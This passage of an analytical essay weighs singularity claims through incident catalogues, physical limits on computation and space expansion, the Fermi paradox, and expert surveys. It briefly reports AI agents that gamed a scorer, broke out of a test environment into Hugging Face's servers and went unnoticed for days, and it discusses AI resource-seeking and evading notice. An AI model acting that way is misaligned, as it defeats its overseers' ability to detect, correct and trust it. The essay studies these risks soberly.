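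People also hear only about the incidents that somebody notices and decides to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled mostly from public documents, took 21 cases from Anthropic's recent system cards (the reports it publishes alongside new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehaved more often. The catalogue says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. In September, OpenAI was still notifying people whom its models had affected in smaller ways.

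Past incidents are an even weaker guide to what stronger systems would do. Better models might recognise an impossible task and stop, which OpenAI is now training its models to do, but they might also be better at avoiding notice. The agents in July left more than 70,000 messages and files behind because they were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. If they had been trying to fool people, the incident might never have been reported.

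## Physical calculations: could machine intelligence fill the universe?

The case for the last of the five claims, that machine intelligence would spread through space, rests almost entirely on calculation. Nothing AI agents have done so far is evidence for or against the claim. Kurzweil's version is the boldest, and it requires something to travel faster than light.

### Kurzweil's 300 years

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and "The Universe Wakes Up". In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and begins to "saturate" the matter and energy around it, meaning that it rearranges them to do as much computing as physics allows.

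Kurzweil calculates in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* that our intelligence would fill the universe within 300 years. He says computing capacity grows at least 1,000-fold every decade, so 30 decades would multiply it by 1,000^30, or 10^90. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe holds about 10^90 bits.

He compares a growth factor with a total, which is a bit loose, but correcting this would strengthen his argument. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites an estimate of 2.4 × 10^21 bits for all the data in the human world. Starting from there, such growth would reach 10^90 bits in about 230 years.

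It's less clear what reaching Lloyd's number would mean. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates how many bits the universe's matter and energy could register and how many operations they could have performed since the Big Bang. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives his totals as at most 10^90 bits and 10^120 operations. On one of Lloyd's interpretations, every particle already registers at least one bit and performs an operation whenever it meets another particle. In this sense, even a rock computes, although it produces no useful results.

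The serious problem is distance. Kurzweil acknowledges that the 300-year figure holds only if the speed of light isn't a limit, which he calls a conjecture. He hopes for shortcuts such as wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant parts of space, and accepts that the spread would be slow without them.

How slow is easy to work out. In 300 years, a front moving at the speed of light gets 300 light-years from Earth. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, put the radius of the observable universe at 46.9 billion light-years. (This is more than its age in years because space has expanded while the light was on its way.) The front would therefore have covered

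(300 / 46,900,000,000)^3 ≈ 3 × 10^−25

of the volume, or about 3 parts in 10 million billion billion.

The same geometry limits growth. If matter is spread evenly, the amount inside the front after t years is proportional to t^3, so its proportional growth rate is

3t^2 / t^3 = 3/t

Growth of 1,000-fold a decade is a continuous rate of 69% a year. The amount of matter the front has reached grows more slowly than that after 4.3 years, at about the time the front reaches the nearest star. Its growth rate is 3% a year after a century, 1% after 300 years and 0.0003% after a million. In practice the rate would be lower for a long time because our galaxy is a thin disc, and once the front has passed through the disc's thickness, the matter it reaches grows more like t^2. No value of r in the growth equation changes this, because r describes how fast software improves, not how much matter there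 is to run it on.

### How much a kilogram can compute

Computers could still do more computation with the matter they already have. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated the limits for a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop".

A bit takes time to change from one state to another that can be told apart from it, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum for that time which depends on the energy available. With energy E, a computer can do at most

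2E / (πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. Putting in all the energy locked up in a kilogram of matter, E = mc^2, gives about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, since each then runs more slowly and the total stays the same. A similar argument from entropy limits the laptop's memory to about 10^31 bits.

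A current AI processor weighs about a kilogram and does roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. That leaves room for improvement by a factor of about 10^35, which would take nearly 120 years at Kurzweil's rate. Using more matter would allow growth to continue for longer. If the world's computers weigh 10^10 kilograms, which is only a guess, the Sun weighs 2 × 10^20 times as much. Together, the two factors allow about 185 years of growth, which fits Kurzweil's estimate that the solar system would be close to saturation within 200 years. After that, growth would be limited by how fast the front reached other stars.

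But Lloyd warns that we may never reach these limits. A kilogram of matter converted entirely into radiation within a litre would have a temperature of nearly 600 million degrees, and someone would have to control all of it. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits that are 1,000 times tighter for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing. It estimates that a more realistic machine, which stores its bits in atomic nuclei, could perform about 10^39 operations a second.

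Heat is likely to matter sooner. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. A machine using the Sun's whole output to erase bits at that temperature could erase about 10^47 a second. Lloyd's limit allows a single kilogram some 4,000 times as many operations a second. Lloyd notes that computers can in principle avoid erasing anything, but unless engineers learn to build them that way, the machine will run short of energy long before it runs short of matter.

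### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford, asked a more modest question than Kurzweil's. They asked what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy reachable at less than the speed of light. These spacecraft would build copies of themselves from material they find.

The calculations depend on two assumptions about technology. The first is that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that already happens in nature, such as making a machine that copies itself as a seed does. The second is that any task people can do can be automated. The second matters more, because automation would make even enormous jobs possible given enough time.

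The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where other machines turn it into thin mirrors orbiting the Sun. The mirrors send more power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half the material is usable, and that new collectors take five years to come into service. Under these assumptions, the machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and remove most of its material in the last four.

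Construction is fast because the panels supply energy to build more panels. In five years, a square kilometre of panels can supply the energy to lift material for about 670 square kilometres more. Six such rounds would be more than enough to enclose the Sun at Mercury's distance with a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Even if each round took 50 years, construction would take only a few centuries. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson.

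### Launching, stopping and surviving the dust

The probes can be small. A one-gram acorn can build an oak tree, and Armstrong and Sandberg think 30 grams is a reasonable guess for a replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. They also do their calculations for a 500-tonne replicator, the weight of Robert Freitas's cautious 1980 design, which would take 500 years to copy itself.

Fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, throw the probes directly at their target galaxies. Most plans for settling space have the travellers hop from star to star, but a longer coast between galaxies costs no extra fuel. A probe needs fuel only to stop, and this is where the weight comes from. For a probe moving at speed v with a rocket exhaust speed w, the relativistic rocket equation gives

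launch mass = replicator mass × exp(artanh(v/c) × c/w)

At half the speed of light, artanh(v/c) is about 0.55. A nuclear fission rocket has an exhaust speed of about 4% of the speed of light, so the exponent in the rocket equation is 13.8 and the launch mass is about a million times the replicator's, or a tonne for each gram.

| Way of stopping | Cruising speed, share of light speed | Launch mass with 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy | Same, 500-tonne replicator |
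|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The paper's title comes from the fusion case. The times assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's light into power and that the launchers waste half of that power. In the last row, the expansion of space slows the probe down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.

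Dust is the main danger on the way. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes to launch so that one can be expected to arrive is

exp(distance × cross-section × density of dangerous grains)

If each probe is folded up to a cross-section of only one square centimetre, this comes to about 31 probes per galaxy for the farthest galaxies, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. Slower probes hit the dust less hard, so two per galaxy are enough.

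When a probe reaches a galaxy, its replicator builds a new swarm around a star and sends smaller, slower probes to the galaxy's other stars. Two or three generations of replicators would reach nearly every star.

### What could go wrong with the plan

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the dust and the rockets' efficiency the weakest parts of their calculations. Both affect the results exponentially, so small errors in them can change the results enormously. If dangerous dust were ten times as common, the farthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each instead of 31. If the fission rocket's exhaust were 10% slower, the probe would weigh nearly five times as much.

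The launchers look difficult too. Even a gun that accelerated a probe at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 140 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest avoiding the barrel by using lasers or particle beams. They argue more generally that every step has alternatives, so no single failure would stop the project.

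A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) objects more bluntly that nobody knows whether a machine can survive such a journey or keep copying itself without errors piling up, and that calling the machine sufficiently advanced doesn't settle the matter. I agree, and I think the 30-gram replicator is the most doubtful part of the plan. An acorn copies itself, but it doesn't make computer chips, and making those takes thousands of companies on Earth.

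In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025), an engineer who works on building machines from lunar materials, is much more hopeful. He thinks self-replication is a near-term prospect, but he doubts that today's language models suit the job, because they haven't learned by sensing and moving in the physical world. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) points out that no existing system can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from an industry that could.

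These objections could mean a long delay before launch, but they matter less to the conclusion, because 11,400 years of collecting energy is a tiny fraction of a journey lasting billions of years. The project would be ruled out only if one of its steps were impossible by every method.

### The part that nothing can reach

The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. The cosmic event horizon is the distance beyond which nothing sent from here now can ever arrive, even at the speed of light. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2026) explains that such a horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. It places ours at a redshift of about 1.8, which means that light now reaching us from galaxies there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Telescopes show those galaxies as they were billions of years ago, and the light they emit today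 will never reach us.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, accordingly separates the affectable universe from the observable one. Egan and Lineweaver's radii give the size of the difference. The event horizon is 15.7 billion light-years away, measured on a map of today's distances, so the reachable share is

(15.7 / 46.9)^3 ≈ 0.04

About 96% of the observable universe is already out of reach, even at the speed of light, and slower probes could reach less than the remaining 4%. At 99% of the speed of light they could reach a little over 2% of the observable universe, and at half the speed of light about 0.06%. Unless something can travel faster than light, most of the universe will stay beyond the reach of the intelligence that Kurzweil envisions filling it.

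On the same map, the horizon moves in by one light-year every year. About six billion bright galaxies are within reach, and roughly one is lost each year. Spending a century checking that a machine was safe to launch would therefore lose about 120 galaxies, or one fifty-millionth of the total.

Distance would also break up the single intelligence, and more completely than the signal delays between planets and stars do. A probe can report back to Earth only if it stops within half the horizon distance, which encloses an eighth of the volume that light from Earth can still reach. Probes in the other seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies could never get a message home.

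This limit depends on dark energy, the name for whatever is accelerating the universe's expansion. Davis reports hints that dark energy may be changing over time. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the horizon would disappear and no longer limit how much of the universe could be reached.

### Would anything want to?

These calculations show that known physics allows a civilisation with one star's energy to send machines to millions or billions of galaxies, but not that any machine would do it.

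Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, draws on the theory of AI to argue that a superintelligence will expand and collect resources unless its designers carefully prevent this. It tries to achieve some goal as fully as possible, and more matter and energy will usually help, whatever the goal is. Even if most alien species were "monks" with no interest in wealth, he writes, their accidents with badly designed AI could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

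The argument is strong for a machine whose goal is to get as much of something as possible, such as the longest list of prime numbers, but much weaker for one whose goal can be completed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and controlling a galaxy wouldn't have helped them do that. A machine with a limited goal might still gather resources to make success more certain, but it would need few of them to be almost certain. If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% after ten attempts and 99.9999% after 20.

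Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, uses the same formula to argue against expansion. People's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each further gain in well-being takes a larger increase in income. If extra resources bring so little, there may be no reason to settle a whole galaxy. Vallstrom adds that sharing requires less sacrifice as a society gets richer, and that superintelligent AIs would face the same evolutionary pressure to cooperate as living things do. As evidence, he cites several centuries of falling homicide rates and more tolerant attitudes in many countries.

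Human history is weak evidence about machines that nobody has built. The logarithm also helps Vallstrom's argument less than it first appears. If every tenfold increase in energy is worth one point, going from humanity's current power use, which Ellery puts at 20 trillion watts, to the Sun's full output is worth about 13 points. Going from one star to a galaxy of 250 billion similar stars is worth another 11, and going from one galaxy to four billion is worth nearly 10. The last step is worth almost three-quarters as much as the first, and by Armstrong and Sandberg's figures it would take a few hours of the Sun's output.

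Impatience would be a better reason for an agent not to expand into space. An agent that valued each year one part in a million less than the year before would place almost no value on a galaxy it could reach in a billion years. The galaxy's value would shrink by a factor of e^1,000, a number with more than 400 digits.

No motive has to be common, though, because one launch is enough. Armstrong and Sandberg list several groups that might launch, whether to settle the universe, to escape their rulers, or to have a backup in case of disaster. A ruling power that wanted none of this might still send "police probes" everywhere to stop the others. A civilisation might even expand only because it feared that another would do so first. The universe would stay empty only if every group able to launch decided against it or was stopped.

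Rivals would also limit each other. Olson calculates how much a newcomer could still claim if it saw another civilisation just beginning to expand three billion light-years away, assuming that both travel at the same speed and neither gives up territory. At 30% of the speed of light, his formula gives the newcomer about 55% of what it could have claimed alone. At 90%, it gives only 6%, because by the time the newcomer sees the rival start, the rival has been spreading for a very long time and has nearly arrived. Fast travel therefore favours whoever starts first, but it doesn't guarantee that one civilisation would own the universe.

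### The empty sky

If expansion is possible and somebody usually wants it, older civilisations should have done it already. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of them. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016), Michael Hart apparently published the first version of the argument in 1975, reasoning that since aliens aren't here, they don't exist. Frank Tipler extended the argument in 1980 from living colonists to intelligent self-replicating machines. He estimated that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could fill our galaxy in about 200 million years, a small fraction of its age.

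The sky counts as evidence in a fairly simple way. Suppose N older civilisations arose close enough to reach us, and each had an independent chance q of launching an expansion that we would notice. The chance of seeing nothing is

(1 − q)^N

If N is 1,000 and q is 1%, that chance is about 0.004%. An empty sky is therefore evidence against there being both many civilisations and a fair chance of expansion, but we can't tell from it which of the two is wrong. Kurzweil keeps q high and concludes that we are probably the first. Someone who thinks intelligent life is common should conclude instead that machines hardly ever fill the space around them, which would count against the fifth claim.

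A popular explanation is that civilisations destroy themselves with AI. Ivliev attributes a version of it to Michael Garrett, who proposes that AI may develop too fast for a species to settle other planets first. But if the AI survives its makers, Olson's argument applies to it, and the sky should be full of AIs. The explanation works only if the AI is also destroyed or never spreads.

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. As *Cosmological thinking* (2010) summarises their argument, a single probe multiplying exponentially could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years, so any species clever enough to build one would see the danger and refuse. The timescale is plausible. Going from one 500-tonne probe to the mass of the Galaxy's stars takes only about 120 doublings, or 60,000 years at Freitas's slow rate, so travel time would be the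 real limit. The argument is weak because it needs every such species to refuse, and one careless species or AI would be enough to start the process.

Hart and Tipler mostly considered our own galaxy, but probes could also have come from others. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. The number rises to 388 million for probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light.

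Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, turns this into a model with just three inputs: how often a galaxy produces an expanding "infection", how fast the infection travels, and when the first ones could begin. By an infection he means any self-spreading change that leaves a region without observers like us. The share of galaxies infected by today is

1 − exp(−kλ)

where λ is the rate at which galaxies produce infections and k depends on the speed and the starting time. With infections possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe is full by now if:

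- one galaxy in a million has ever produced an infection that travels at a tenth of the speed of light
- one galaxy in a billion has ever produced one that travels at close to the speed of light

The thousandfold difference arises because the volume an infection covers grows with the cube of its speed. The formula also has a sharp threshold, since multiplying λ by ten takes the universe from half full to 99.9% full. Kipping deliberately left out almost everything else, including probes that break down and civilisations that change their minds, so that readers could see what drives the result.

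But as Kipping discusses at length, nobody can live in an infected region, so observers always find themselves in one of the gaps, however rare the gaps are. We can therefore infer little from our existence alone about how full the universe is. Kipping also tries a different rule, under which we should expect to live in a universe with many observers. Under that rule, if infections and observers both become more common as civilisations do, the best guess is that the universe is about 63% full. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

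Observations of distant galaxies are better evidence, because light from a galaxy occupied by machine intelligence would reach us before the machines did. If the machines left a galaxy 100 million light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light, light from their departure would arrive about 900 million years before them. At 99% of the speed of light, the difference would shrink to about a million years. If occupied galaxies look different from others, the absence of visible ones is therefore stronger evidence against slow expansion than against fast expansion.

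Astronomers have searched for Dyson spheres, which are energy collectors surrounding a star. The star's energy would leave the collectors as waste heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. Ellery reports that searches with two infrared satellites found no Dyson spheres, although dust around young stars can look much the same. Ivliev cites a larger survey that found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by such heat.

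These searches would miss a civilisation that used little energy, and Ivliev thinks a sensible civilisation would use little. In his "quiet expansion" proposal, AI systems send out small probes as backups and observatories, and allow each to make only two or three more. This limit is also his answer to Sagan and Newman. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near the Earth in about nine hours. Such a probe could cross the Galaxy in ten million years without anyone noticing.

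Ivliev still concludes that no old civilisation within reach got that far, because quiet probes would be so cheap and useful that somebody would have sent them here. This conclusion seems premature, since hardly anyone has looked for objects that small. Ivliev suggests searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in the solar system. Ellery suggests checking the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which nuclear reactors may have left in the ground if a visiting probe ever built them from lunar rock.

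## Surveys and forecasts: who expects this and when

Several research groups have surveyed people who build or study the technology, and a few well-known forecasters have named years. No calculation gives a date for any of the five claims.

### Internet experts in 2006

For *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006), the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a US research group, and Elon University asked 742 people what they expected by 2020. In one scenario, "intelligent agents and distributed control" would cut people out of activities such as surveillance and security so completely that technology "beyond our control" would create dangers and dependencies. Nobody would recognise these until it was "impossible to reverse them", and change would keep accelerating.

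Of the respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% didn't answer.

According to Pew Research Center's chapter on this scenario, many of those who disagreed were engineers and computer scientists who objected to the word "impossible". Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from unplugging it. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson thought people could reverse any technical change as long as they controlled the police and other armed forces, though doing so might take a social and economic collapse. The programmer Seth Finkelstein called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and said it was always about 20 years away.

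Those who agreed mostly cited the growing complexity of systems and declining human oversight. The writer Howard Rheingold said power grids were already too complex to control predictably at all times, so parts of them periodically failed. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, could have answered either way. She wrote that people always have control but often give it up, as when an airline agent says the computer won't allow something. Kulveit and colleagues built much of their 2025 argument about delegation on the same observation.

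Baker's point that people can switch the machine off has held up fairly well, but someone has to know when to do it. OpenAI could still switch off its agents in July 2026, but the alert that led it to do so came eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

The 54% who disagreed may include people who were worried about technology, because the scenario bundled several predictions together and allowed only one answer. A person who expected serious dangers but thought them reversible would probably have disagreed. Elon University, however, said in its press release that these respondents expected technology to stay under human control and weren't concerned about it. Many respondents also said they were more afraid of the people who would control the technology. Few mentioned the singularity, and most of those who did expected it long after 2020, if ever.

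The sample also wasn't random, since Pew invited people it considered experts and encouraged them to invite colleagues. It's hard to say whether the scenario came true, because it involved dangers that nobody would have noticed yet.

Pew and Elon University later asked 540 experts about 2035. beSpacific reports that 56% thought designers would not make smart machines that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions in their lives. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 42%, because the later question was about a much milder loss of control.

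### AI researchers in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The research group AI Impacts emailed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. It reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. The invitation described the subject vaguely so that people with strong views on AI risk wouldn't be more likely to reply. Each person saw only some of the questions.

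The question about an intelligence explosion went to 299 people. It concerned the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, progress in AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that the argument was "broadly correct", the same as in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022.

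Other answers were more cautious than these seemingly even odds of Good's explosion. Respondents considered a future in which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point was 20%, and the median chance of AI vastly better than humans was 10%. Within 30 years, the figures were 80% and 60%. The typical respondent seems to have expected machines to far surpass people eventually, but not suddenly.

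Each respondent also saw one of three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause named in the question | People asked | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

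These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so the outcome in the last row can't be more likely than the one in the first. Yet the last row's median is twice as high. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. Perhaps a disaster is easier to imagine when the question names a specific cause.

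Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is very odd. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

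Some of the forecasts have already proved too slow. Respondents expected AI to take about 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. By August 2026, OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten such problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This is a reason to distrust the survey's later dates, but it doesn't mean every other skill will arrive decades early.

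### Interviews and polls since 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth.

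People at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said insiders had seen one objection after another proved false. Academics said scepticism was part of their culture, and one participant said anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants noted that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. People who already expect automated research are also more likely to join the companies, so the split isn't good evidence that inside knowledge changes minds.

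One participant thought AI might need five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. METR's measurements suggest that most of those doublings had happened by November 2026, though on a different set of tasks.

The interviews are better evidence about reasons than about numbers, because Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited partly by searching for those who had written about self-improvement, and used an AI model to sort some of the answers. Six participants worried about concentration of power, and one former company researcher feared that the first to automate AI research would gain permanent control over AI's future. This is close to the single-winner argument, except that the winner would be a company or a country.

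Polls of the public are weaker evidence still. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a poll by the science news site Live Science in which 46% of respondents wanted to halt AI development because of existential risks. Readers who choose to answer a poll aren't a representative sample of the public, and people can want a halt without thinking disaster is likely.

In July 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put an 11% chance on OpenAI announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. AGI is roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas. Predicting an announcement isn't quite the same as predicting what OpenAI's machines will be able to do.

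### Dates that have passed and dates still to come

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He gave the range because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives Kurzweil's dates as around 2029 for human-level AI and around 2045 for the merging of people and computers.

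| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Four years left |
| Ian Pearson, British Telecom | By 2006 | Conscious robots with superhuman intelligence | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | About 2029 | Open |
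| Kurzweil | 2005 | People and computers merge | About 2045 | Open |
| Musk | 2024 | AGI | 2025 | Missed, according to Electrek |

Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reports that Elon Musk then moved his date to 2026. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* lists his date as 2029 and describes his predictions as "consistent", which is hard to reconcile with the change Electrek reports.

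Vinge's forecast looks much better than it did ten years ago. AI already beats people at many tasks, but he described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", after which progress would accelerate beyond any hope of control. If a machine proved theorems better than any mathematician but people still decided what it worked on, it would meet at most part of his description.

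### Musk and Altman: "in the singularity"

In January 2026 Musk said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he meant an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially, surpasses human intelligence and brings extraordinary abundance. He compared this moment to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. The comparison makes his claim hard to test, because an astronaut crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special.

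In February, Musk said that a social network where AI agents talk to one another was the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). This is the closest he came to the idea of linked machines, but a network of agents isn't one agent. On 22 July, he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances and the Hugging Face incident.

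Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He had explained what he meant a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*, which describes a gradual process in which "wonders become routine" and people still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he distinguished this from a system rewriting its own code without help. Axios reported in August 2026 that people at the AI companies still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers.

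Neither man's explanation includes a single AI in control of everything. Although Altman says the industry is building "a brain for the world", he describes a personalised service and wants superintelligence to be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Avoiding such concentration may be harder than he makes it sound, since one company could control a model that a billion people have access to.

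Other leaders used similar words for different things. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI had effectively arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity only "in the foothills of the singularity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the singularity they were claiming. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports his view that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't.

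Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face agents had escaped their test environment but hadn't set their own goals or sustained themselves. He is right that they didn't sustain themselves. Whether they set their own goals is less clear, because people set the test but the agents came up with the attack.

The singularity has probably started if the term means that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but not if it means that events have passed beyond human control.

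### Who gains from the prophecy?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a Noema essay, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology "prophets" promote a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. The story is useful to the people who tell it, because stopping the builders of superintelligence looks pointless if it is coming anyway, and the builders seem like the natural people to write the rules if only they understand the danger.

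Electrek similarly argues that Musk's claims help link Tesla to the excitement about AI while its car sales fall. In the January interview, Musk also called Tesla's humanoid robot "the most important product ever".

The usual reply is that people with little to gain say similar things. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. In July 2026, Shivam reports, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing AI development in case they were needed.

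A warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it has something to lose. Suppose a chief executive would have an 80% chance of warning about runaway AI if the danger were real and a 60% chance if it weren't. Hearing the warning should multiply the odds of danger by only 80/60, or about 1.3. If an employee would have a 5% chance of resigning in protest if the danger were real and a 1% chance if it weren't, a resignation should multiply the odds by five. These numbers are invented, and several resignations shouldn't count as independent evidence, because people who work together persuade each other. Resignations should also be weighed against the fact that most employees stay.

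The reply weakens the suggestion that the fear is only marketing, but it doesn't address O'Sullivan's other point, that the companies present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe. Someone who resigns because a company is careless isn't agreeing that it should be in charge.

### The question the surveys left out

None of these surveys included a question about whether one AI would control most of the world's connected systems. Pew's scenario came closest, but it involved multiple "intelligent agents" and "distributed" control. AI Impacts asked about losing control of "AI systems", which could mean one machine or many competing ones. It also asked how likely it was that at least some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

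Multiplying answers from different surveys doesn't give the probability of the whole scenario. A 50% chance of an intelligence explosion times a 10% chance of disaster from lost control gives 5%, but the 10% wasn't conditional on an explosion, and a disaster doesn't need a single AI. A useful survey would ask the same people for the chance of each of the five claims, given the earlier ones. It could also show half the respondents the whole scenario first and ask them for a single probability. The two halves would probably disagree, as the answers about tasks and occupations did.
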